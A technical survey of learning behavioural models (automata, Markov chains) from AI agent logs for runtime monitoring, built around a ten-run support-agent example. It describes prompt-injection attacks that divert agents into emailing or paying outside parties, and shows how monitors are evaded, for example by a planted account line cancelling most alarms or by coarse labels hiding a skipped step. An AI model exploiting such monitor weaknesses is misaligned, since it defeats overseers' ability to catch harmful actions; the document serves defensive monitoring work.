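# Learning behavioural models of deployed AI systems from their logs for runtime monitoring

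## What a model learned from logs is and how it serves as a reference

A deployed AI system's logs record what it does. For an agent, a program in which a language model chooses the next action, they consist largely of tool calls, such as opening a ticket, searching a database or sending an email. Engineers can fit a small model of the usual order of steps to these logs and compare each new run with it while the run is in progress. When a run departs from the model, the monitor raises an alarm or holds the call until someone reviews it. The technique comes from two older fields, the inference of automata from examples and intrusion detection on Unix machines, and many of its difficulties were already present in them.

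With a model learned from logs, nobody has to specify in advance everything the system may do, but the model depends on what the logs happen to contain.

### Ten runs of a support agent

Suppose, for example, that a customer-support agent has four tools. Read opens a ticket, search looks something up in a knowledge base, summary writes a note on the case, and send emails the customer. The agent's logs contain ten runs. It called read, summary, send in six of them; read, search, summary, send in three; and read, search, search, summary, send in the last one.

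Each of these ordered records is a trace. The engineer turns a step into an event by discarding the ticket number, the search terms and the text of the email and keeping a single symbol, here the name of the tool. The alphabet is the finite set of symbols the model distinguishes, and here there are four. The ten traces contain 35 events.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, including a start state and a set of accepting states in which a run may end, and a transition function that gives at most one next state for each pair of state and event. A natural DFA for this log has five states: the start state and one state for each tool, which means that tool was called last. It has six transitions: start to read, read to summary, read to search, search to search, search to summary, and summary to send. To check a trace, one begins at the start state and follows the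 transition for each event until the trace ends or a transition is missing.

Other automata fit the log equally well. The most restrictive one has a separate state for every distinct prefix of a logged trace. It has ten states and allows the three logged sequences but nothing longer or different. State merging turns this automaton into the compact one and determines how much the model generalizes beyond the log.

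A Markov chain adds a probability to each transition, and that probability depends only on the current state. We can estimate these probabilities by counting. After read, the agent went on to summary six times and to search four times, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. After search, it went on to summary four times and to another search once, which gives 0.8 and 0.2. Every other step had only one continuation. The probability of a whole run is the product of the transition probabilities along its path, and its surprise, measured here in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that product.

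| Run | Times in the log | Path in the five-state DFA | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read, summary, send | 6 | yes | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| read, search, summary, send | 3 | yes | 0.32 | 1.64 |
| read, search, search, summary, send | 1 | yes | 0.064 | 3.97 |
| read, search, search, search, summary, send | 0 | yes | 0.0128 | 6.29 |
| read, send | 0 | no | 0 | infinite |

The double search made up a tenth of the log, but the chain gives it a probability of only 0.064. The chain doesn't track whether the agent has searched before, so it uses the same transition probabilities after every search. The four runs that stopped after one search or continued after the second therefore lower this probability.

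Suppose that in a new run the agent reads a ticket and its next call is send. The monitor is in the state for read, which has transitions for summary and search but none for send. The monitor only has to check whether the transition exists, and it can do so before the email leaves. Replay fitness, the share of a trace's events that the model can follow, is one half for this run. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) uses nearly the same case to motivate Praetor, a gateway between an agent and its tools. In that case, an attacker plants text that tells the agent to skip the summary and email an outside address. A filter that looks at calls one at a time may find nothing wrong, since the agent is allowed to send email and the address is well formed, but the order of the calls reveals the attack. Praetor's states are finer than the five-state DFA's because each one records the current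 tool and up to three calls before it.

### Unseen, improbable, harmful

The table has no column for harm, and the ten traces contain no information that could fill one. Whether a run is in the logs, how probable it is under the model and whether it does damage are separate matters, and none of them determines another.

The triple search never occurred, yet the DFA has a path for it and the chain gives it a probability of about 1 in 78. A model can also exclude behaviour that did occur. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) drop any transition that appears exactly once in the training logs, unless it is the only way out of its state. On the ten-run log, their filter would delete the step from search to search, and the tenth run would then count as a deviation from a model trained on it.

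A deviation is a run that the reference model forbids or assigns a low probability, and it is not necessarily an attack. An agent that goes straight from read to send may be under attack, or it may be sending a receipt that a customer asked for and that needed no note on the case. Praetor makes errors of this kind, and Dang reports that 2.0 per cent of benign tasks failed with its gateway in place. An attack can also follow a normal sequence of calls. An agent that reads a ticket, writes a summary and then emails the customer's data to a thief produces the most probable trace in the table, because the abstraction drops the recipient's address, which is the only thing wrong with the run. Praetor therefore also learns bounds on the arguments of calls.

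Real measurements from well before AI agents show the same pattern. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the system calls (requests to the operating system) made by the mail program sendmail. They noted which calls followed which within a short window, then counted mismatches in new traces. With a window of eleven calls, a forwarding loop, in which two accounts pass the same mail back and forth, produced 2.3 per cent mismatches. An intrusion through an old mail alias, which let a remote user alter files, produced 0.3 per cent. Any threshold between those figures flags the loop, which is a nuisance but not an attack, and misses the intrusion. They also expected to miss attacks in which an intruder grabs a file just before a privileged program restricts access to it, because the program would still make its normal calls.

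### A learned model against a written rule

A written rule, unlike a learned model, starts with someone deciding what ought to happen. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) provides a language for such rules, built on temporal logic, in which an engineer can require every search call to be followed eventually by a cite call. The rule stays the same however often the agent has followed it in the past. The paper gives the example of two runs that end in the same answer to a question about a code base. The agent searched and read files first in one run, and answered from memory in the other, which fails the rules. If the agent had usually answered from memory, a model learned from its logs would treat that run as normal.

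Suppose the support company requires a search before every reply. Six of the ten logged runs break this policy, but a monitor based on the learned model would not flag them, because the model gives their sequence a probability of 0.6. Conversely, an agent that opens the same ticket forty times, then searches, summarises and replies, complies with the policy. The monitor would flag this run at the second opening, because the learned automaton has no transition from read to read. Each check detects problems that the other misses, so neither can replace the other.

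Rules and automata also differ in when a monitor can detect a violation. A monitor cannot detect a violation of "every search is eventually followed by a cite" until the run is over, and Elkoussy and Perez check such rules afterwards. With an automaton, a monitor can detect a step that has no matching transition as soon as it occurs. Omissions at the end of a run are harder for a learned automaton to catch. Cho and colleagues make every state accepting, so the automaton would accept a support run that stops after read without answering the customer. A Markov chain that treats the end of a run as an event would give that run a probability of zero.

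Both approaches existed in the 1990s. Fink, Levitt and Ko had formally specified which operations privileged Unix programs were allowed to perform. Forrest and colleagues replaced the specification with traces of normal runs, and saw it as an advantage that nobody had to work out the permitted behaviour from the program code. However, the traces could not establish that the behaviour was correct. An engineer can still turn a learned description into a policy by reviewing it, for example by reading through the support agent's six transitions and removing the one from read to summary.

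### Gold's theorem and the limits of positive examples

In 1972, Biermann and Feldman published a method for inferring state machines from samples of their behaviour. It merges states whose possible continuations agree for the next *k* steps, and Cho and colleagues still use it as a baseline. E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that no method of this kind can succeed in general if it has only examples of behaviour that does occur.

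*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) carefully sets out the definitions that Gold's result needs, because many writers have got the theorem wrong. A language is a set of finite sequences over a finite alphabet. A text for a language is an endless list that contains every sequence in the language at least once, in any order, and nothing else. A learner is a function that takes the list so far and returns a guess at the language. It identifies a language in the limit if, on every text for that language, its guess is eventually correct and never changes after that. It identifies a class of languages if it does this for each member.

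By Gold's theorem, no learner can identify a class of languages in the limit from text if the class contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. In the original form, Theorem I.8, the learner is computable and names its guess by a program that lists the language, and the result holds even if a computable procedure must generate the text. The theorem applies to the regular languages, which are the languages that DFAs can describe, because they include every finite language and many infinite ones.

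The support agent illustrates the proof. Let L1 be the set of runs with at most one search, L2 the set with at most two, and so on, and let L∞ allow any number. We can give any learner runs from L1 until it settles on L1, then mix in runs with two searches until it settles on L2, continuing through the list. If it never settles on the current language, we keep supplying runs from that language forever, and the learner fails on it. If it always settles and moves on, the whole sequence is a text for L∞, and the learner fails on L∞ because it changes its guess infinitely often. A learner that jumps to L∞ after the first run with two searches fails when the truth is L2, because positive examples can show that a guess is too small but not that it is too large.

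Logs contain only positive examples. The ten traces record sequences that occurred, and none shows that a sequence cannot occur. Failed runs are positive examples too, because the system produced them, and Cho and colleagues count both successful and failed trajectories as positive in Gold's sense. Gold's other kind of data, the informant, labels each sequence as inside or outside the language. With an informant, a learner can identify the regular languages and far larger classes. A person who inspects runs and marks some as unacceptable supplies a little of the information an informant would.

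Johnson doubts that Gold's theorem has much bearing on children who learn to speak. It covers every possible text, however perverse, and he likens its relevance to that of Gödel's incompleteness theorem for people who make calculators. His doubt may apply to monitors too, since ordinary use of a support agent is not a text that an adversary has arranged to fool the learner. But Gold's setting is also easier than practice in two respects. It guarantees that every sequence in the language eventually appears and that no sequence from outside it ever does, and neither is guaranteed in real logs.

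In practice, one can get around the theorem by considering fewer candidates. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 exactly when this works: each language in the class must have a finite subset of sequences that no smaller language in the class contains. The five-state automata of the running example meet this condition. With five states and four events there are 20 possible transitions, each present or absent, so there are about a million automata instead of infinitely many. The three distinct sequences in the log use all six transitions of the learned DFA, so any automaton of this type that can follow them has at least those six. This settles the answer, but only among automata of the chosen type. If the software around the agent caps searches at two, no automaton with one state per tool can express the cap, however many more runs are logged. Cho and colleagues therefore say that they recover an automaton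 of the observed steps, not the one that generated them.

### From program text to language models

A Unix program's code determines which system calls can follow which, so a learner that observes enough runs approaches a definite set. Forrest and colleagues built their sendmail profile from 112 constructed messages. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 profile entries, each recording one call that follows another at a given distance. In the 10,000 calls for which they plotted the profile's growth, almost no new entries appeared after about the first 3,000 calls. In a 1998 follow-up, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji used normal behaviour from live use as well as from constructed cases.

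Unless the surrounding software imposes an order, an agent's language model chooses each step afresh, so the same request can lead to different runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this variation by running six models on 19 tasks ten times each, 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so the variation came from the models alone. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 on average and the arguments 0.69. Ten runs of one task contained between 1.6 and 3.3 distinct tool sequences on average, depending on the model. The tasks were short and the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures will not carry over to current systems. Switching off random sampling does not guarantee identical runs, because small differences in what the tools return can change later steps, as *Recursive Semantic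 Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out.

Some of this variation is related to whether runs succeed. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task into halves by how stable their tool order was. The more stable half got 90.2 per cent of runs right, and the other half 61.2 per cent. Variation in arguments had no significant relation to success. These results are encouraging for behavioural models built on tool names, but they concern mistakes on a task and provide little evidence about attacks, which may change only the arguments.

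Agent logs are also more ordered than the freedom of the language model would suggest. Across twelve public datasets, Cho and colleagues found alphabets of 6 to 42 events, and knowing the previous event removed 51 to 68 per cent of the uncertainty about the next. On a customer-service benchmark, one automaton built from the traces of four language models could follow every event in the traces of each. They take this as evidence that, within such task suites, the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of steps more than the choice of model does. An automaton with one state per event accepts many different sequences, so perfect replay is fairly easy to achieve. Theirs still rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9 per cent of shuffled traces on the datasets where they tested this. However, an attacker does not shuffle the steps, and a run that goes wrong at one step is much harder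 to catch.

A model learned from logs can serve as a reference only if the system has a usual way of working. Forrest and colleagues described the extreme case, in which every possible short sequence turns up in normal operation and no anomaly can be detected. An agent with many tools and open-ended instructions is closer to that case. Dang designed Praetor for agents with one role, a narrow task and a small, stable set of tools.

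## Turning raw logs into sequences of events

The support agent's ten runs were already short lists of tool names, the form a learning algorithm needs. Raw logs mix prompts, arguments, tool results, error messages and times, often from several runs at once. An engineer has to decide which fields to record, where a run begins and ends, what counts as one event, and whether arguments and results affect the event's symbol. These decisions make up the abstraction. If it maps two runs to the same trace, no model learned from the traces can distinguish them.

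### Which fields to record

Elkoussy and Perez represent a logged call by the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the run. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a broader logging scheme that also covers the agent's reasoning and its exchanges with outside services and data stores. Operators can't always get that much data. The detector in *TraceAegis* (2025) is meant for cases where prompts and reasoning are confidential, and uses only the inputs and outputs of tools and the order of the calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can collect.

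*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording twelve fields for every event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, the system's state before and after, and a trust domain, which marks how far the data's origin can be trusted. All twelve are easy to record at the time of the call, but a time or an approval that nobody logged usually can't be recovered later. It therefore makes sense to log more fields than the model will use and leave the extra ones out of its alphabet.

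### Where a run begins and ends

For the support agent, one ticket is a natural choice for a trace. If the engineer instead treats a whole working session as one trace, and the agent handles two tickets in it, the trace is read, summary, send, read, summary, send. The learned automaton then has a transition from send to read, so a monitor based on it will not flag an agent that answers one customer and then immediately opens another customer's ticket. With one trace per ticket, the monitor would flag that step as a deviation.

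When an agent works on several tickets at once, the combined log can contain steps that occurred in no single run. For example, if the agent reads ticket A, then ticket B, and only then writes its summaries, the log contains a step from one read to another. Missing or reordered entries can also create false steps. An identifier on every entry lets the engineer separate the runs, but none of the three agent-safety benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues audited records a session identifier.

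It is harder to decide where a trace should start and end when the log records a conversation. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, a run has about seven user messages on average. In 52.5 per cent of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user explicitly gave permission before the agent made a call that changed data, each time in reply to a proposal from the agent. Starting a new trace at every user message would separate the proposal from the permission and the action. Shortening long runs also loses earlier context. One of the detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) keeps at most the last 16 calls, so its sequence input for a longer run omits whatever the agent looked up at the start.

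### What counts as one event

The same run can give traces of different lengths, depending on how we divide it into events. Cho and colleagues assign a symbol to every message, so a tool call and the tool's reply are two events. In their retail customer-service data, the tool's reply always followed a call to fetch an order's details. We learn nothing about the agent's choices from that reply, yet it lowers the average surprise per event, so we can't compare averages from two monitors that divide runs differently. Elkoussy and Perez avoid the separate reply event by making the result part of the call.

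An abstraction can also drop steps. Kekatos and colleagues describe a run with four calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion. Their abstraction reduces it to two events, an approval and a destructive action. Those two events are enough to check whether an approval came before the deletion. They would be a poor basis for modelling the agent's usual order of work, because a run that skipped the search and the read would give the same trace.

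### Whether arguments and results enter the alphabet

If each event records only the tool's name, the support agent's email to a customer and its email to a thief produce the same trace (read, summary, send). Collecting more runs or changing the threshold won't distinguish them, because any score computed from the trace is the same for both.

Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same structure, in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number the lookup returned, while in the attacked run it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The second account number is suspicious only when compared with what the agent saw earlier.

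Putting the address into the symbol would turn emails to ten customers into ten different events, each seen once, and an email to an eleventh customer would cause an alarm because its event was new. It is better to encode a relation, for example with one symbol for an email to the address on the ticket and another for an email to any other address. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a general version of this idea. It records whether each argument value came from the user's prompt, a trusted source or an untrusted one, and uses this to decide whether to allow the call.

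Encoding an action's result in its symbol can also be useful. If the tenth logged run contained a second search because the first had found nothing, separate symbols for empty and successful searches would explain the repeat, which otherwise looks random.

Each added distinction between events increases the amount of log data needed to learn the model, however. An automaton with a start state and one state per event has *n*(*n* + 1) possible transitions for an alphabet of *n* events, so the support agent's four tools give 20. Splitting send into two events raises this to 30, which is harmless. Adding five yes-or-no attributes to each of the four tools would give 128 events and 16,512 possible transitions, and a log of ordinary size would not contain most of the transitions that an acceptable run might need. The opposite approach is to pool rare events. The 16-call detector replaces every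 tool absent from its normal training runs with a single "unknown" symbol, so it cannot distinguish a new calendar tool from a new payment tool.

### How far detection depends on the record

Kekatos and colleagues measured how much richer records help a monitor. They replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks sequences of events against rules in temporal logic. Because no agent ran during the test, they could check the same behaviour with more or fewer fields. Their rules are written by hand, so the detection rates don't carry over to a learned automaton. However, the limits that come from the traces still apply, because a learned model would have to work from the same events.

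The recordings came mainly from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, text is planted to divert an agent from its user's task. The main test used runs by GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Of these runs, 123 were benign and 6,680 were attacked, 1,931 of them successfully. STAC has 483 attack chains in which each call looks innocent on its own and the last one does the harm. Each of five rules required approval before one class of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

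The rules fired on 70.1 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8 per cent of the STAC chains, but also on 29.3 per cent of the benign AgentDojo runs. The order of events has little effect on these figures. An AgentDojo user sends one message and the agent then works alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything and a rule against payments without approval fires at every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of benign runs, and a list of risky tool names would have given the same result. STAC allows several user messages, but only three of its 483 chains have an approval before the harmful step.

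They then took the payment rule alone and added fields to the banking record one group at a time.

| What the record contains | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Alarms cancelled by one planted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% | not applicable |
| Also the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| Also a verified source for the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Also approvals | not testable | not testable | not testable |
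| Also times and system state | not testable | not testable | not testable |

Recording the recipient made it possible to narrow the rule so that it fired only when the agent paid someone who had not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in account data. This reduced false alarms from 11 to 6, though in only 25 benign banking runs, and lowered detection by about nine percentage points. Across 700 benign banking runs from all the models in AgentDojo, the change removed 75 false alarms, which is a useful reduction. It couldn't have added any, because the narrower rule fires only where the broader one does. A similar rule for emails, which allowed recipients found in the user's directory, reduced false alarms from 15.2 to 10.9 per cent and detection from 42.5 to 39.2 per cent.

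The last column of the table shows the effect of an attack on the record itself. Kekatos and colleagues inserted one line that named the attacker's account and was formatted like a genuine account entry. This removed the alarm for 94 per cent of the flagged banking attacks, because the payee now counted as known, and for 99 per cent of the flagged email attacks. They then counted a payee as known only if a lookup by the agent had returned it. With this change, the planted line no longer cancelled any alarm, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat this check.

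The same weakness would affect a learned model whose alphabet has different symbols for known and unknown recipients. An attacker who can influence the rule that assigns these symbols can make a harmful call appear in the trace as a normal event. The secure and insecure versions of the rule give the same results on logs without attacks, so an engineer who tests only on such logs won't notice the difference.

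### Fixed extraction rules

The simplest way to assign symbols is to have a program apply a list of rules in a fixed order. Cho and colleagues first look for a tool call and use the function's name as the symbol. If there is none, they look for an action tag, such as a click or a typed entry, and then for a command in a block of code. If nothing matches, the symbol combines the sender's role with the type of content, such as text from the user. They adapt the rules to each dataset. For one coding agent, they sort raw commands into groups such as search, edit and execute, which together with the message types gives 24 symbols.

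Such rules take little compute and give the same result every time. But they need someone who knows the agent, and Cho and colleagues leave discovering them automatically to future work. To see how much the level of detail matters, they compared several levels, the coarsest of which kept only the role of each message's sender. Replay fitness was at least 0.999 at every level. This is weak evidence that the level doesn't matter, because high fitness is easy to achieve and merging symbols makes it easier still. Their test of failure prediction is more informative. It used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. The finer alphabet did at least as well as the coarsest on ten of twelve datasets. Its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.20 higher on the four datasets where roles alone left three symbols or fewer.

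*Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes an alphabet of four letters: X for exploring, V for verifying, P for planning and E for executing, which is the default. The rules take recent context into account, so reading a file that the agent has just written counts as V and reading a new one as X. Using tool names as events would lose that distinction. But the support agent's summary and send would both become E, so its normal run would be X, E, E. A run that skips the summary would become X, E, and the learned automaton has a path for it. The five-state DFA exposed the attack because it had no transition from read to send, but with these letters that transition looks the same as the normal one from read to summary. P has a further weakness, because the agent's own language model assigns it, so a manipulated agent could mislabel its steps.

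Keyword rules can misclassify events in ways that are hard to foresee. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by looking for fragments of words in their names. The fragment "ack", meant for acknowledgements, also matched "slack", so 595 calls that invited users to a Slack workspace or removed them from one counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in those runs. Correcting this raised detection on the Slack tasks from 40.3 to 63.9 per cent. Even after the corrections, the rules agreed with hand labels on only 47 of 54 tool names. Under other reasonable classifications, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0 to 79.9 per cent and false alarms from 26.0 to 43.9 per cent, so differences between monitors may partly reflect how the tools were labelled.

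Poor labels don't always do that much damage. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, a keyword rule for identifying tools that change something was right 95.7 per cent of the time when it matched, but it found only 44.0 per cent of such tools. The comparison labels came from an AI assistant, so they may contain errors too. Using them instead of the keywords changed one detector's AUROC by at most 0.024. However, that detector used nine features besides the count of matched calls, such as the length of the run and the number of distinct tools, whereas an automaton relies only on its events.

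### Categories from a language model

Tool names are of little use when an agent does most of its work through one general tool, such as a command line. Most events are then "run command", and only the free text shows what the agent did. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build an alphabet of events from this text in three stages.

1. The language model receives the interactions from all the runs and proposes categories. An action category describes what the agent did and may name a target. An observation category describes how useful the result was and what it concerned.
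2. The model receives the full list of categories and merges those that mean the same.
3. For each run, the model receives the whole sequence and the merged list, and assigns an action category and an observation category to every step. If the answer is not in the required format, the program asks again.

Each pair of categories is one event. The resulting traces go to Alergia, an algorithm that learns a Markov chain by merging states. If the support agent worked through a command line, the first stage might produce both "look up refund rules" and "search policy", which the second would combine. Inventing the categories takes a capable language model, but a smaller model can assign them to new runs because that is a simpler classification task. The program also stores frequent commands for each action category so that an engineer can check the labels against them.

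Lopez-Miguel and colleagues do not report how often the labels were right. A few wrong labels may not matter for explaining an agent's strategy, which was their aim. Wrong labels matter more for a monitor, and their effect depends on the stage at which they occur.

Suppose in the third stage the model labels one summary as a send. The trace read, summary, send becomes read, send, send, which adds two transitions that never occurred. One of them, from read to send, is the step that should expose an agent that skips the summary, so a single wrong label in the training logs can make the monitor miss the attack. The same error in a new run causes a false alarm. Even a small error rate affects many long runs. If the model mislabels 2 per cent of steps independently, errors occur in about 7 per cent of runs of the support agent's average length and 55 per cent of runs with 40 steps. Filtering out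 rare transitions may remove some of the spurious ones, but it may also remove rare, genuine behaviour.

A mistake in the second stage is harder to notice. If the model merges "email customer" and "email third party" as synonyms, the distinction disappears from every trace, so no transition looks odd and the monitor raises no alarm. Repeating the third stage won't reveal the mistake, since the merged list no longer separates the two categories. To find it, someone has to read the list and the examples behind each category.

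Labels can also differ systematically between training and use. In the third stage, the language model labels each step using the complete run, whereas a monitor has to label it without the later steps. A search that looks like preparation for a refund in hindsight may look like idle browsing at the time. Using a smaller model to label new runs can also shift the labels, and the monitor may then treat the change of labeller as a change in the agent. It seems safest to relabel the training logs one step at a time with the model that will run in the monitor. The labeller also reads tool results, so an attacker who can place text in them has another way to influence the trace.

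### A tree of predicates

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tool names as actions and learns the states from the logs. At each tool call, the program records the tool, its arguments and result, and the current values of variables the developer has selected. These include the task, flags such as whether tests have passed, and running figures such as the number of steps or errors. The program then generates yes-or-no conditions on these variables, called predicates, that test whether a number exceeds a threshold, a flag is true, or a list is empty. It arranges the predicates in a decision tree, and each leaf becomes a state of the model.

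The program selects the predicate that best predicts which tool the agent will call next. Let B be a set of snapshots and p(a) the share of them in which the next call is a. The uncertainty about the next call is the entropy

H(B) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

A predicate π divides B into B₁, where it is true, and B₀, where it is false. Its information gain is the reduction in entropy:

IG(B, π) = H(B) − (|B₁|/|B|) H(B₁) − (|B₀|/|B|) H(B₀).

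The program splits the snapshots by the predicate with the largest gain, then repeats this on each part until no gain exceeds a chosen minimum.

The support agent's log contains five snapshots taken just after a search. The next call is summary in four of them and another search in one, so H(B) is 0.722 bits. The predicate "the agent has searched at least twice" is true for one snapshot, which is followed by summary, so the entropy is zero. It is false for the other four, of which three are followed by summary and one by search, so the entropy is 0.811 bits. The gain is 0.722 − (1/5 × 0) − (4/5 × 0.811), or 0.073 bits.

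This split corrects a fault in the five-state chain, which used the same probabilities after every search. With separate states for the first and second search, a Markov chain gives the double-search run a probability of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, which matches its share of the log. It also gives a third search a probability of zero, based on a single run. A minimum gain of 0.1 bits would have prevented the split. The developer sets this minimum, so the method still depends on a person to choose the level of detail as well as the variables.

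Predicting the next call is a convenient target because it needs no labels, but it has no connection with harm. Suppose the developer does record whether an email's recipient matches the address on the ticket. In the ten normal runs it always matches, so splitting on this predicate has zero gain and the tree ignores it. An email to a stranger then ends up in the same state as an email to the customer, even though the log records the difference. Koohestani and colleagues mention other possible targets, such as whether a run goes on to violate a stated property, but somebody would have to state the property first. If a distinction matters but never varies in normal use, an engineer has to add it to the alphabet by hand or check it with a separate rule.

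The published test is small. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 baseline traces of random file operations, with varying lengths and proportions of reads and writes, and 1,000 test traces with artificial anomalies, including extreme lengths, unbalanced reads and writes, and malformed file paths. The program detected anomalies of length and proportion, but produced many false positives for proportion. They report no rates, and attribute the false positives to some states covering too many different situations. The baseline may also have contributed, since its traces already varied in their proportions of reads and writes. Random file operations also lack the regular order that makes agent logs worth modelling.

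TriCEGAR's proposed remedy is a refinement loop, which had not yet been built. In this loop, a model checker, a program that tests a model against a stated property, finds a path that violates the property. The monitor then looks for that path in the recorded traces. If no trace supports it, the program attributes the violation to an overly broad state, splits that state with another predicate and rebuilds the model. The prototype could record runs, build the first tree, estimate the probabilities, compute bounds on success and failure, and score runs. It also lacked predicates on the meaning of text and automatic translation of general properties into terms of the learned model. The loop would again choose splits by information gain on the next call, so refinement alone would not make the tree separate right recipients from wrong ones.

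## Learning the structure by merging states

Once the logs are sequences of events, the learner builds an automaton from them. The automaton has to allow some sequences that aren't in the logs, because otherwise the monitor would raise an alarm at every new variation, however harmless. State-merging algorithms start from the strictest automaton that fits the logs, which allows only the logged sequences, and merge states that seem to represent the same situation. They differ mainly in how they decide that two states are the same.

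### The prefix tree

The strictest automaton is the prefix tree. To build it, the learner takes one trace at a time, follows existing transitions from the start state as far as they match, and adds new states for the rest of the trace. The support agent's tree has ten states, shown here with the number of runs that reach each one.

```
start (10)
└─ read (10)
   ├─ summary (6)
   │  └─ send (6)
   └─ search (4)
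      ├─ summary (3)
      │  └─ send (3)
      └─ search (1)
         └─ summary (1)
            └─ send (1)
```

Some of these states look alike. The agent always went on to send after the sequence read, summary and after the sequence read, search, summary. If the learner merges the states these two sequences lead to, the new state has the transitions of both. Both have a transition for send, and the automaton must stay deterministic, so the two states after send must merge too. Von Berg and Aichernig call this an implied merge in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), a paper on an open-source library for learning automata.

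A single merge can imply many others. Suppose the learner merges the state after read with the state after read and then search. Both have a transition for search, so the state after the second search has to join them, and the merged state has a search transition back to itself. All three also have a transition for summary, so the states after summary merge, and then the states after send. The first merge therefore reduces ten states to four and allows any number of searches.

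Merging keeps every path, so the merged automaton still allows all the logged runs and may allow new ones. Verwer and Hammerschmidt explain in *FlexFringe* (2022) that learning a small automaton that fits the data is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always succeeds, but state merging is a heuristic that works well in practice.

### Merging by what follows or by what came before

Biermann and Feldman's *k*-tails method merges two states if the same sequences of up to *k* events follow them in the tree. With *k* = 1, the state after read and the state after the first search match, because summary or search can follow either one. Merging them implies the merges just described, so the resulting model has four states and allows any number of searches.

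With *k* = 2, those states no longer match. After read, the agent can search twice in a row, but after the first search it can search only once more, because no logged run has three searches. The state after the second search differs from both, because only summary and then send can follow it. The learner merges the three states after summary into one and the three after send into another, which leaves six states and allows only the logged sequences.

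Last-event merging combines all states that the agent reaches by the same event, whatever events follow. Cho and colleagues do this and then remove some rare transitions. The merging alone turns the support agent's tree into the five-state DFA with a start state and one state per tool. Merging the two search states creates the loop.

Another option is to merge states only if their last *w* events are the same. With a window of two, the state after the first search has the history "read, search" and the state after the second has "search, search", so they are not merged. The state after the second search has no transition for a third. The resulting model has seven states.

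| Automaton | States | Runs it allows from start to send |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | 10 | the three logged sequences |
| k-tails, *k* = 2 | 6 | the three logged sequences |
| Last two events | 7 | the three logged sequences |
| k-tails, *k* = 1 | 4 | read, any number of searches, summary, send |
| Last event | 5 | read, any number of searches, summary, send |

If an eleventh run had three searches, both of the stricter automata would allow any number of searches, so they have not learned a limit of two. With a window of two, another search would follow the pair search, search, which creates a loop. K-tails with *k* = 2 would merge the state after read with the state after the first search, because the same pairs of events would now follow both.

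A longer window gives an automaton that is at least as strict. For example, any step that follows a pair of events in the log also follows the second event of that pair, so a window of one allows every step that a window of two allows. A window of zero merges all states into one, with a loop for each event, and a window as long as the longest trace gives back the prefix tree. Praetor in effect uses a window of four, which merges nothing on the support agent's log. Longer windows also need more states. With 24 distinct events, there are 25 possible states for a window of one, 601 for two and 14,425 for three, although the automaton includes only those that occur in the log.

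Whether the extra states are useful depends on how far apart related events are. Suppose the agent has a fifth tool, cite, which it uses after the summary if and only if it has searched. The log then contains the runs (read, summary, send) and (read, search, summary, cite, send). Last-event merging joins the two summary states, so the automaton allows a run with a search but no citation. A window of two keeps these states separate. So does k-tails with *k* = 1, because a different event follows each summary. If the agent always translated the summary before citing or sending, both methods would need to consider one more event.

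### RPNI and the use of negative examples

K-tails and window merging need only the logged runs, but someone has to choose *k* or *w*. In 1992, José Oncina and Pedro García published RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), which avoids that choice but needs examples of sequences that the system should not produce. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (2025) explains that RPNI considers everything that can follow a state, whereas k-tails considers only the next *k* events.

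The algorithm colours the states to track its progress. Red states are settled, blue states are the next ones to decide on, and the rest are white.

1. Build a prefix tree from all the examples, positive and negative, and label the states as acceptable or unacceptable where the examples determine this. Colour the start state red and its successors blue.
2. Try to merge a blue state with a red one, including all implied merges. The attempt fails if it would put an acceptable state and an unacceptable state together.
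3. If the attempt succeeds, keep the merge. If the blue state can't merge with any red state, colour it red.
4. Colour the successors of red states blue, unless they are already red, and repeat until no blue states remain.

Suppose a reviewer marks the sequence "read, send" as unacceptable, which adds an eleventh state to the support agent's tree. The monitor has to classify runs before they finish, so we label every prefix of a logged run as acceptable.

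RPNI first merges the state after read into the start state, since nothing conflicts. It then merges in the state after the first search, which forces it to merge in the state after the second search and combine the three summary states. It cannot merge the combined summary state into the start state, because a send is acceptable after summary but forbidden from the start state, and the merge would combine an acceptable state with an unacceptable one. The summary state therefore turns red. The state after the forbidden send also turns red, because it is unacceptable and cannot merge with either red state. Finally, RPNI merges the state after summary and then send into the start state.

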